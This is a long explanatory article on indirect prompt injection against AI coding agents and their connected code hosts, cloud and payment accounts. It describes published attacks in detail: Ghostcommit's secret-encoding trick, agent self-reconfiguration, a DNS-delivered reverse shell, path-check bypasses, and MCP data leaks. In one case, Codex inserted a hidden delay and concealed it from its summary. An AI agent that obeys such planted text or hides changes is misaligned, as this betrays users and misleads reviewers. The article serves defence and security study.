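# Developer, Cloud and Payment Systems as Targets of Prompt Injection in AI Agents

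## What a coding agent can reach, and how planted text redirects it

AI coding agents are programs that write, test and release software with little step-by-step human direction. In each agent, ordinary software runs a language model in a loop and gives it tools: a shell for running commands, a file editor, a web browser and connections to outside services. Developers now connect agents to their own machines, accounts on code-hosting sites such as GitHub, the automated pipelines that build and publish software, and cloud and payment accounts. In all of these places, the agent acts with the authority of the person or job that runs it. Authority here means the actions that a credential, such as a key or access token, allows on particular resources for a particular time.

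This arrangement exposes the connected systems to indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider writes instructions into something the agent will read and the agent then acts for that outsider instead of its user. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the same attack on a chatbot, which produces bad text that a user can read and reject. In a coding agent, the attack produces commands, edited files and network requests. The attacker's gain, or injection payoff, therefore depends on what the agent can reach, and may be a secret, a changed file, a published package or money.

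### The agent loop

The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the model's context (the text it works from), runs the tools and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach), any guidance the user has saved, and the user's request. It then sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The harness carries out the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can run to hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a final message and control passes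 back to the user.

Bolin's example is a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model's first tool call reads the file, and the harness adds its contents to the same prompt that holds the user's request. Whoever last edited the README has therefore contributed to the text the model uses to produce its next tool call. Each new prompt includes all of the previous one until the harness condenses a long conversation to save space, so a sentence the agent reads early in a session can still affect a command it runs much later.

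Many tools come from outside the harness through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). In the MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a host is the application that contains the model, a server offers the tools and data of some service, and a client inside the host connects the two. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, and Claude's public directory listed over 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

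An MCP server for a code host or a payment company usually needs a credential for that service. The Model Context Protocol's March 2025 rules make authorization optional and direct servers that run on the user's own machine to take credentials from the environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts. WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, describes the same arrangement in the July 2026 revision. The model need not see the key. It returns a tool call, for example to refund an order, and the server attaches the stored key and passes the request on. The payment company receives a valid request and cannot tell whose instruction led to it. Bolin also notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from MCP servers are outside the sandbox and must enforce their own limits, so a user can tightly restrict the shell and still leave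 a payment tool unrestricted.

### Why the model has no reliable boundary

The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison misleads people. A programmer can keep data separate from database commands with a parameterised query, which passes the user's text in a form that the database can never interpret as a command. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one from everything so far. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system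 to approve it, and the line may work just as the recruiter's own instruction does.

Developers do try to mark the difference. Codex labels every item in the prompt with a role, and the system's instructions carry the most weight. Other developers wrap outside content in tags, or train models to prefer the user's instructions over anything in a document. These measures lower the odds of a successful attack, and David C recommends some of them, but he says the underlying technology does not itself make the distinction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, adds that persistent attackers have consistently got past explicit delimiters. How often models obey planted instructions depends heavily on the model and the harness. Liu and colleagues recorded success rates of 41% to 84% against 2025 versions of two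 popular assistants. By contrast, a test that Willison discussed in an August 2026 post found no successes in 720 attempts against newer Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

A coding agent can't ignore every instruction it finds, because its work depends on some of them. A README explains how to run the tests, and a bug report lists the steps that reproduce the bug. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads as trusted guidance, exist only to direct the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that users also tend to give short, underspecified requests and expect the agent to fill in the rest from what it discovers. To follow only legitimate instructions, the agent would have to work out whether the author of each one had the right to ask for that action, and the text offers little reliable evidence of that.

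Outsiders can plant text in many places, which Liu and colleagues group into files in the workspace; rule files and "skills" that developers download from one another; and live content from connected services. In the Windsurf editor, an attacker could plant instructions in a filename alone, because the harness copied filenames into the prompt. Anyone with a text file and a week-old GitHub account can publish a skill for others to download.

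### A borrowed authority, not a stolen password

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) distinguish authentication, which verifies the identity of whoever makes a request, from authorization, which grants someone access to something. A person who steals a password defeats authentication because the service mistakes the thief for the user.

An agent redirected by an injection still connects with the right key, from the usual machine, and requests something the key allows. A second login factor therefore does not stop the attack, a new password does not stop the next attempt, and the service's log shows the legitimate account. Unlike a password thief, however, the attacker can act only through the agent's tools, only while the agent runs, and only if the agent obeys. Those limits disappear if the agent reveals the credential itself, since the attacker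 can then log in from anywhere.

Security engineers knew this pattern long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had to record usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user, without breaking into anything, supplied the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information.

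Hardy argues that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its own permission and that of the user who invoked it, and had no way to specify which one a given write relied on. He rejects the idea of having the compiler check file names, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have good reason to write there. He adds that the output code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler later received the extra permission. A developer likewise gives an existing program extra permission by connecting a payment tool to an agent that already reads public bug reports.

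His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a resource and authorizes its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

This carries over to agents only in part. A programmer can specify which capability belongs to which operation, but a model produces its tool calls from a context where all the text is mixed together, and nobody can say with confidence which sentence led to a call. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and expects the confusion to remain. Capabilities, or any other narrow grant, can still limit what a confused agent can do. He estimates the potential damage by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and taking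 the worst case.

### Least privilege

This leads to another old idea, Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reproduced for a university course in Levchenko's *Principles*, 2017). Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, starts from no access, so each permission needs a justification.

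The rule is harder to apply to agents. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. A user describes an agent's task in a sentence, and the task may change partway through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating such a sentence into an enforceable policy as an open research problem. That is fair in the general case, but many decisions don't require a general solution. For example, a person who asks for a bug fix can usually tell that the job involves no refunds.

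### The lethal trifecta, and what it leaves out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the private data and send it out. GitHub's own MCP server once gave agents all three. An agent using it could read public issues that anyone might have filed, access private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the contents of those repositories.

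Removing any one of the three stops the theft, and Willison generally finds the outgoing route, or exfiltration channel, the easiest to cut. But it is difficult to find every channel. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it let the network tool ping run without approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a planted instruction could put a stolen key in the address that ping looks up, so that the lookup would send the key to the attacker.

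The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent can do damage by deleting a database or paying an invoice without sending out any secrets, so even a perfect block on outgoing data would not prevent that damage. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges this gap and welcomes Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) as a way to fill it. Meta's rule allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to "change state or communicate externally".

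Shortly afterwards, Willison objected that untrustworthy input combined with the power to change state can cause harm even when nothing sensitive is within reach, a combination the rule treats as safe. The rule's coverage depends on what counts as sensitive. If a payment account does, Meta's rule already covers the fraudulent refund. It offers less protection for things nobody thought to label sensitive, such as a public code library that contains no secrets but that thousands of other programs install. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and lists excessive privileges among the problems it does not solve.

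### Five questions for comparing systems

Five questions reveal differences between code hosts, build pipelines, cloud accounts and payment services that a test for data theft misses.

1. What authority does the agent hold? The answer covers everything its credentials allow, including permissions that nobody expects it to use.
2. Who can write what the agent reads? This may be a few colleagues, or anyone with a free account.
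3. How does the attacker collect the gain? Stolen data needs an exfiltration channel. A payment arrives by itself, and sabotage needs no collection.
4. Can the owner undo the damage? Version control can restore an edited file, but nobody can recall a secret that has left.
5. How soon would someone notice? A broken build may attract attention within minutes, and a copied key perhaps never.

Suppose a small shop keeps the code for its checkout page in a public repository. A customer reports that a discount rounds the wrong way on orders of three items. Below the report, a stranger adds a comment asking whoever handles it to refund one dollar on a certain order. A developer tells an agent to fix the bug. The agent has a token that can read and change all of the shop's repositories. It also has the live payment key, which the developer connected last month for another job.

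The agent's authority thus extends to all the shop's code and to its money, while anyone with an account on the site can write what it reads. The refund would go straight to the stranger's card with no exfiltration channel involved. The shop could reverse a bad code change from the version history, but it would have to ask the stranger to return the dollar. A reviewer would probably spot the code change the same day. The refund might go unnoticed until someone reconciles the accounts. The task itself requires much less:

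| Authority | Does the bug fix require it? |
|---|---|
| Read the bug report and this repository | Yes |
| Edit a working copy and run the tests in a sandbox | Yes |
| Push a new branch and open a pull request | Yes |
| Merge the change into the main branch | No, the developer can do this after review |
| Read or change the shop's other repositories | No |
| Change repository settings or pipeline files | No |
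| Call the payment service in test mode | Only if the tests depend on it |
| Issue refunds with the live payment key | No |

The developer can match this list only as closely as each service's credentials allow, but can disconnect the live payment key without any special feature. If the agent has neither that key nor another route to the shop's money, the stranger's request fails whether or not the model obeys it. A token limited to this repository also keeps the shop's private code out of the session. The stranger can still try to influence the code on the new branch, because the task requires permission to write there, so the developer has to catch any such change when reading the pull request.

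## Files and the shell on a developer's machine

An agent on a developer's computer usually runs under the developer's user account. Desktop operating systems control file access mainly by account, so any program the developer starts can read nearly everything the developer can. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that Android, by contrast, keeps third-party apps out of one another's files.

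A developer's home directory, which holds their files and settings, contains much of what an attacker would look for. The .ssh folder holds keys for logging in to servers and code hosts, and the .aws folder holds credentials for Amazon's cloud. Project folders contain source code and often an environment file, usually named .env, which stores API keys and database passwords in plain text. The browser's profile folder holds session cookies, which websites accept as proof that the user has already logged in and passed any second-factor check. Some browsers encrypt their cookies, but many of the other files are protected only by the account's permissions. Secrets are also stored in environment variables, which a program inherits from the terminal that started it and can read without opening a file.

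A key copied from a laptop may give access to a company's servers, cloud account or payment service. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore treats the contents of these folders as a major target.

### Reading secrets

In July 2026, the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri–Kansas City demonstrated Ghostcommit, an attack that makes the victim's own agent write stolen secrets into the project's code. The attacker first opens a pull request that adds an image and an AGENTS.md file referring to it. The malicious instructions appear only as text inside the image. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports that the change passed review even though the researchers had put the words "malicious prompt injection" in the image.

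The attack stays inactive when the project accepts the pull request. Days later, a developer asks an agent for a routine feature, such as a module that counts tokens. The agent loads AGENTS.md, opens the image, reads the .env file and writes the feature. Near the top of the new code, it adds a constant that encodes the contents of .env as a long list of whole numbers. Once the developer publishes the commit, the attacker can convert the numbers back into text. Secret scanners, which search code for strings that look like keys, do not decode lists of numbers. In one complete run, the Cursor editor with a Claude Sonnet model produced a list of 311 numbers on the first attempt.

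The group tested eleven combinations of tool and model. A second article, Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026), reports that the secrets leaked in 100% of runs under Cursor and under Antigravity, Google's coding editor. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that the same Sonnet model leaked the secrets in both editors but refused in Claude Code. The model alone cannot explain the difference. Harnesses differ in their general instructions, in how they load project files and images, and in their checks on tool calls, and this comparison does not show which mattered.

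The attack works only if a project accepts the file, the attacker can read the resulting commit, and .env contains real secrets. Getting a project to accept the file is easier than it may seem. In a sample of 6,480 pull requests that Hyrax describes, 73% had received no meaningful review.

### Writing files that gain power later

Some text files determine what an agent may do. An agent's settings can include an allowlist of commands it may run without asking and a list of MCP servers for the harness to start. If the agent can edit those settings, an attacker can use a harmless-looking file edit to gain permissions the user never granted.

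Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, had this flaw in July 2025. It stored its settings in the user's VS Code editor configuration file, outside the project, and could write to that file without asking. *Amp Code*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes two ways to exploit this. An injected agent could add commands to the allowlist, or it could add an MCP server, which Amp then started immediately. In the demonstration, a comment in a small C program led Amp to add a server that only opened the calculator, but an attacker could have substituted any program. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw within days of the report.

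The same weakness appeared in other products. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let instructions hidden in source files turn on automatic approval of terminal commands. They list similar vulnerabilities in Zed, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and some took effect before the developer saw any warning. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* explains that Amazon Q's extension for VS Code exposed cloud credentials by starting MCP servers listed in a project's files. By December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk had found more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI coding editors, and he told The Hacker News (2025) that general attack chains affected every editor he tested.

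Moving sensitive settings out of the project folder helps only if the agent cannot write to the new location. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* recommended this move after finding that Kiro, Amazon's coding editor, could reconfigure itself, a vulnerability Amazon fixed in August 2025. Amp already kept its settings outside the project, but the attack on it worked because Amp could write there too. In July 2026 the security company Intezer (2026) demonstrated a new attack on Kiro in which hidden text on a web page led the agent to edit an MCP settings file in the home directory. Kiro asked the user to approve fetching the page, but it changed the file without asking and then loaded the new server automatically.

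Instruction files can also give an attacker lasting influence. In *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, NVIDIA's red team built a small Go project that depended on a malicious library. The team gave the project to Codex in an isolated environment without internet access and asked it to change a greeting. During the build, the library detected the Codex environment and wrote a new AGENTS.md file with instructions to insert a five-minute delay into the program and not mention it in reports. Codex followed these instructions and also added a code comment asking AI summarisers not to mention the delay. The summary of the resulting pull request omitted the delay.

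OpenAI replied in August 2025 that the attack did not significantly increase the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment, since a malicious library can already run code wherever the project runs. The library could have introduced the delay itself. But the agent puts the change in the project's own source, where it would remain after someone removed the library, with a misleading description under the developer's name. OpenAI has since documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input, following separate research on Codex described in eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*.

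### Running and deleting

An attacker who can get the agent to run a chosen program does not need a clever encoding or a settings file. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, June 2026) shows how to do this with a repository that contains no malicious payload. Hall and Engelbrecht work for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI systems.

A developer gives Claude Code a link to the repository and asks it to get the project running. The agent reads ordinary setup notes and installs a package. When it tries to use the package, it gets an error with an instruction to run an initialisation command first, as many legitimate packages require. That command starts a script, which looks up a text record in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses, and runs whatever text comes back. The attacker controls that record, which in the demonstration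 contained a reverse shell, a program that connects out to the attacker's server and accepts commands from it. The developer saw only two lines of routine setup messages.

The attacker could then run commands as that developer, copy every key in the environment, and add a login key or scheduled job to regain access later. Because the payload sits in a DNS record, the attacker can replace it at any time without changing the repository. A code scanner would find only the DNS lookup, and the agent never sees the commands the script will run.

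Following the same setup notes by hand would have compromised the machine in the same way, so the demonstration is as much about running a stranger's code as about prompt injection. An agent makes this old mistake easier because it tries to fix the error and continues without a person reading the script. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show users what a setup command will run, including anything it downloads. That would help only if the harness then ran the exact text it had shown, since the attacker can change the record in between. The post describes a successful attack but doesn't give a success rate.

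*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes attacks that use repository squatting, in which an attacker sets up a repository that an assistant will fetch in place of a genuine one. Six coding assistants, including Cursor, Gemini CLI and Copilot Chat, ran code from such repositories. The files' contents never led an assistant to refuse, even when the planted text was crude and openly addressed to AI agents. In the subtler version, the README recommended a verification script that looked like a normal utility.

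An attacker can also use the shell to destroy data, which the owner usually notices sooner than other kinds of harm. *Your AI, My Shell*, by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), cites a Cursor user who complained that the editor had tried to wipe the computer during normal work, with no attacker involved. The user noticed too late to save some critical data. Version control can restore committed files, but not unsaved work or personal files elsewhere in the home directory.

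### AIShellJack's measurements

*Your AI, My Shell* also introduced AIShellJack, the test behind the success rates of 41% to 84% that the same researchers later cited. The researchers took 314 attack tasks covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. They described each task in neutral technical language in a coding rule file, a type of instruction file, then gave the editor an ordinary request to refactor a codebase (reorganise its code without changing what it does).

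The tests used Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102, with Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Cursor's Auto mode, which chooses a model for the user. Newer versions have since superseded all of them. Across five codebases, Cursor in Auto mode carried out between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks. On one TypeScript codebase, the researchers compared every configuration:

| Editor | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
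|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Auto mode | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

As with Ghostcommit, the same model behaved differently in different tools. Of the two named models, Gemini was more vulnerable in Cursor and less vulnerable in Copilot, so a ranking of models from one editor may not hold in another.

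In Cursor's Auto mode, attacks that searched for or altered credentials succeeded 68.2% of the time on average. Attacks that sent data out succeeded 55.6% of the time, but only nine of the 314 tasks were of this kind. An attacker doesn't need to know how the victim's files are arranged, because the agents adapted their searches. When told to find cloud credentials, one assistant scanned the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the home directory to make it more efficient.

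The researchers pushed the rates up by automatically approving every command and by counting an attack as successful even if the agent ran only part of the target command. When they checked a sample of the successes by hand, 89.6% had fully carried out the intended action. They also ran each test only once. On the other hand, nearly every attack used the same simple template, which a determined attacker would improve on. In a smaller trial with 20 tasks, weakening the template's wording that presented the command as a required step left no successes in one version and one success in another.

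Changing the developer's request made little difference in that trial, where 15 to 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded each time. But *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a later study of poisoned repositories, found that the type of task changed the success rate by as much as 4.5 times. Requests to run tests were especially risky, because agents treated the planted files as part of the project's tooling and rarely raised an alert. Vague requests were somewhat safer, because the agent often stopped before it reached the malicious step. The later study is the better guide on this point because it varied the tasks more systematically than the earlier trial.

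### How path restrictions fail

Many attacks on local files would fail if the agent could open only the project folder. A simple way to arrange this is to give the agent a file tool that checks each path before opening it. Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server works this way. The user chooses the permitted folders, and the server compares every request with that list. In 2025 researchers found two ways around the comparison, which Glama's *Index of Reported MCP-Based Security Vulnerabilities* records as CVE-2025-53110 and CVE-2025-53109. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known software flaw.)

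CVE-2025-53110 let an agent access paths outside the permitted folder. The server checked only whether the requested path began with the permitted one, as Willison notes in *The Summer of Johann*. If a user permitted /work/shop, for example, a request for /work/shop-payroll would pass because the two paths begin with the same characters, even though they are different folders.

CVE-2025-53109 involved symbolic links, which are files that point to a file or folder elsewhere. A link inside the permitted folder can point to the .ssh folder. If the server checks only the link's own location, the operating system follows the link and the agent can read the SSH keys stored there through a path that looks permitted.

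A sound check on a file path first follows every link to find the file's real location, then compares whole folder names, and prevents anyone from swapping the file between the check and the opening. Even then, the check covers only the file tool, so an agent that also has a shell can use an ordinary command to read a private file that the check would block.

Lists of permitted commands have a similar weakness. Before version 2.3, Cursor let commands built into the shell run even when the user's allowlist was empty, according to Liu and colleagues. Even a correct list can fail, because a permitted command can start another program. For example, the harness receives the request to run the tests but does not monitor what the test script does next. NVIDIA therefore recommends enforcing the limits through the operating system, which can apply them to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

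### Building a sandbox step by step

An agent fixing a rounding bug for a small shop's developer needs the shop's code, the programming tools and perhaps a few packages from the internet. A sandbox can restrict the agent to roughly these resources through several separate limits. NVIDIA's red team considers limits on file writes, protection of configuration files and network controls mandatory, and recommends the other limits.

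Allowing the agent to change files only in the project folder protects shell startup files such as .zshrc, which run whenever the developer opens a terminal. It also stops an attacker from placing a fake copy of Python where the developer's other programs would find it, or from editing Git's settings to send data to a different server.

**The agent should not be able to create or edit its own configuration files, including those inside the project.** These include settings, MCP server lists, instruction files and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at certain events). Many harnesses start hooks and local MCP servers outside the sandbox, so one edited line can let an attacker run commands there. NVIDIA advises against letting the agent make these changes even with the developer's approval. The developer should make them by hand.

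The sandbox should limit which files the agent can read. An agent fixing a rounding error does not need to open the .ssh folder, the browser profile or other clients' code. Some programs need a few files from outside the project when they start, so the sandbox can allow those reads during startup and block them afterwards.

A sandboxed program normally inherits the terminal's environment variables, so a developer who blocks access to the .aws folder can still expose the same cloud key through those variables. It is safer to start with no credentials and add only those the task needs. A separate program called a credential broker can hold the long-lived key and issue short-lived tokens, so the agent never has the original. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* recommends this kind of secret management for whole companies.

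**All network traffic can pass through a proxy that allows connections only to listed addresses.** This would have stopped the reverse shell in the 0DIN demonstration from reaching the attacker's server. DNS needs its own restriction because lookups can carry stolen data, as with the ping command in Claude Code. NVIDIA recommends permitting only designated DNS servers. Those servers also need to filter lookups, since a server that forwards all of them will forward the stolen data too.

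Most sandboxes share the operating system's kernel, its central component, with the rest of the computer, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder. Deleting the sandbox after each task prevents old code and forgotten keys from building up.

Occasionally the agent will need to do something outside these limits, and the developer can approve it. NVIDIA recommends asking for approval every time. If the harness saves the developer's approval of a change to .zshrc, an attacker can use the same permission later. But when there are too many requests, people start approving them without reading. Broad permissions inside the project, with firm limits around it, keep the number of requests low.

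### Defaults in Codex, Claude Code and Kiro

Few developers build all of this themselves, so a tool's default settings matter. Codex runs the model's shell commands in an operating-system sandbox with the network off by default, according to Adversa AI's *OpenAI Codex Agent Security Risks*. Codex also automatically loads project instructions and MCP server settings from the repository. Bolin explained that the sandbox does not cover tools from those servers.

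As one of its safeguards, Claude Code shows a dialog when a developer opens a project, asking whether they created or trust it. The security company Adversa AI found that, after a single yes, a repository's own settings file can approve an MCP server that the repository also supplies. The server then runs outside any sandbox with the developer's full privileges, even if the model never calls it. Since version 2.1, the dialog has not listed what the user is about to allow. Claude Code is stricter about some other settings. For instance, if a project file would turn off permission prompts, Claude Code either blocks it or shows a prominent warning.

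In the Kiro attack that Intezer demonstrated, the editor asked for approval to access the web page the user had just requested, but then changed its own settings without asking.

Of the three products, Codex has the firmest default limit on shell commands. But all three have let MCP settings add programs that the shell's restrictions do not cover. A developer can check an unfamiliar repository's MCP and settings files in a plain text editor before opening it in any of these products, or open it in a virtual machine that holds no credentials.

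### Misusing a permitted path or service

A sandbox enforces rules about files and addresses. It has no way to judge whether a permitted action serves the user. The attacks described above show how much each limit can achieve:

| Attack | Limit that would block it | What the attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Amp settings change | Protected configuration files | Misuse the tools the agent already has |
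| 0DIN reverse shell | Network allowlist | Run commands inside the sandbox and alter the project |
| NVIDIA's AGENTS.md attack | Protected instruction files | Have the malicious library edit the source code directly |
| Ghostcommit | No real secrets in the project or environment | Add other unwanted code to the commit |

Ghostcommit is the hardest of these attacks for an ordinary sandbox to stop. The agent reads the project's .env file and writes the stolen data into the source code, both of which are within its normal permissions, so it never has to contact a suspicious address. For most coding tasks, a developer can put dummy values in .env and keep the real keys on the server that runs the finished program.

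Code written in a sandbox can also do damage later. Liu and colleagues report that attacks still succeeded when the agent had no direct terminal access, because it put malicious system calls into source files that developers would run in their normal work. If the shop's developer runs the tests in an ordinary terminal, the new code can access the whole home directory. Running the tests in the sandbox postpones that exposure until someone has reviewed the change.

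Network allowlists have the same problem with shared services. Willison recounts that a list of common dependencies for the web version of Codex once included a Microsoft Azure domain where anyone could rent a server, so an attacker could receive stolen data at an approved address. That domain was easy to remove, but a coding agent can rarely work without access to its code host, which is also a shared service.

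*AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub* (Ticong, 2026) describes how coding agents can leak internal data without any attacker. The security firm Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on GitHub, after coding agents had used public workarounds to share screenshots. A proxy that checks only the destination's name would have allowed every upload, because private and public repositories share the same address. The agent's GitHub credential determines which of them it can write to.

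## Accounts on code-hosting sites

A developer who connects an agent to GitHub, GitLab or Azure DevOps (Microsoft's service for hosting code and tracking work) usually lets it act through their own account. That account may have access to an employer's private code, a client's project and a public hobby project. GitHub says its official MCP server lets an agent browse and search code in "any repository you have access to". An agent with a single access token can therefore read text written by strangers as well as private code.

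An agent whose access token covers both public and private repositories has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. It can be exposed to untrusted text, since anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository. It can also read private repositories and publish their contents in a public comment or pull request.

The cases below involve an assistant that a developer runs interactively. Agents in pipeline jobs receive tokens of their own, with different permissions.

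### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* demonstrated a complete attack in May 2025. The security company set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories for personal projects. Any GitHub user could file an issue on the public repository. The researchers filed one that led an AI agent to look through the owner's other repositories and publish information about the owner.

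The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the game's open issues. The agent worked through them until it found the planted one, read the private repositories and opened a pull request on the game's public repository. The pull request disclosed details including the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. A user who had asked only about a Pacman game might well have refused a request to read a private repository. Invariant argues that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls, so the demonstration applies to them more than to users who check each one.

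Nobody had tampered with the MCP server. Invariant therefore says that the problem is in the design of the agent system and that GitHub can't resolve it with server patches alone. A server can still filter what goes in and out, and GitHub has since added several filters.

In August 2025, GitHub began scanning the inputs of tool calls in public repositories for secrets such as keys (GitHub, 2025). The server blocks a call that contains one, though the user can usually override the block. This would not have stopped Invariant's attack from leaking a salary, which doesn't look like a key. An attacker could also evade the scan by having the agent encode a key first, as in Ghostcommit.

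In December, GitHub (2025) added a filter that removes invisible characters, hidden HTML and other concealed text from issues and pull requests before the model receives them. The filter is on by default, but it does not remove instructions planted in visible text. The same release introduced lockdown mode, an optional setting that hides text written by outside contributors. Of these changes, lockdown mode comes closest to preventing the Pacman attack.

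### The Azure DevOps finding

Manifold Security, another security company, found a similar weakness in Microsoft's Azure DevOps MCP server in July 2026. The attacker is already a contributor to one project and wants to read another. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes how the attacker opens a normal-looking pull request and puts instructions in its description as an HTML comment. The website doesn't display the comment, but the MCP server passes the full text to the agent.

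In Manifold's test, a reviewer asked an agent to review the pull request. The agent ran a pipeline in a different project, read a confidential wiki page there and posted the page as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker could read it. It could take each of these steps because it held the reviewer's personal access token, a credential that lets a program act for a user. The token also gave access to source code, secrets and work items. Manifold considers it normal for reviewers to have more access than the people whose code they review, since reviewers are often more senior.

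Microsoft had already partly defended its server with spotlighting, which puts markers around outside text. The tools that return wiki pages and build logs applied the markers, but the tool that returns a pull request did not.

The attack also requires an agent that runs tools without asking for permission. Manifold reproduced it in that configuration with both Copilot CLI and Claude Code. The Hacker News gives no success rate and found no public report of its use in a real attack.

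Microsoft called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk" and pointed out that the attacker needs write access to a project. It advised customers to limit access and to review proposed changes before giving them to an AI tool. Review helps little here, because a reviewer using the website can't see the planted text. Microsoft did not say whether it would change the code, and on 21 July The Hacker News confirmed that the pull request tool still lacked the markers. None of the headlines on Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Blog* from late August to 21 October announced a fix, although Microsoft could have changed the code without posting about it.

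The private data ended up in public in the GitHub demonstration, but in the Azure DevOps case it only had to move to a project with different members. A company with no public repositories can therefore still be vulnerable to its own contractors and junior staff, or to anyone who takes over one of their accounts.

### Is this the user's mistake?

Some programmers blamed a badly configured token for what happened in the GitHub demonstration. In *GitHub MCP exploited*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one commenter argued that anyone who gives a model a credential should assume the model can do whatever the credential allows. The commenter thought developers should use GitHub's fine-grained tokens, which can be limited to a single repository.

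This is correct for the Pacman demonstration. The user wanted a summary of public issues, which required no access to private repositories. A token limited to the game's repository would have prevented access to the salary. The user could also have kept the confirmation prompts.

The official setup instructions, however, do little to lead users to such a token. The July 2026 version of GitHub's guide to running the server locally tells users to create a personal access token and "enable the permissions that you feel comfortable granting your AI tools". This bases permissions on how much the user trusts the tool, but it is safer to base them on what the task requires. A developer who trusts Claude may reasonably feel comfortable granting it every permission, even with no reason to trust the person who filed the latest issue.

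Users of the other two services have less control at the point of connection:

| Service | What the standard setup gives the agent | What a review of one pull request needs |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, local server | Whatever permissions the user chose for the token | Read access to one repository |
| GitLab | The user's existing permissions, with most groups of tools on | Read access to one project |
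| Azure DevOps, hosted server | A connection to a whole organisation, with all tools on | Read access to one project's code and pull requests |

An agent that posts its own reviews also needs permission to comment, which an attacker can use to get data out.

In the issue *API access control governance for MCP tools*, GitLab acknowledged that the tools had "full OAuth user privileges" (OAuth lets a user approve a program's access to an account) and proposed separate read and write permissions for code, issues and other resources. When the MCP server became generally available in October, GitLab (2026) still described each action as running under the user's existing permissions. According to GitLab's documentation, the server also rejects group access tokens, which belong to a group of projects instead of a person and could otherwise have kept an agent out of the rest of a developer's account.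 A developer can set a similar limit by creating a second account that belongs only to the relevant project.

In its setup guide, GitLab makes users responsible for guarding against prompt injection and advises them to exercise extreme caution or use the tools only on objects they trust. A maintainer of a popular public project can hardly limit the tools to trusted objects, since much of the job is reading reports from strangers.

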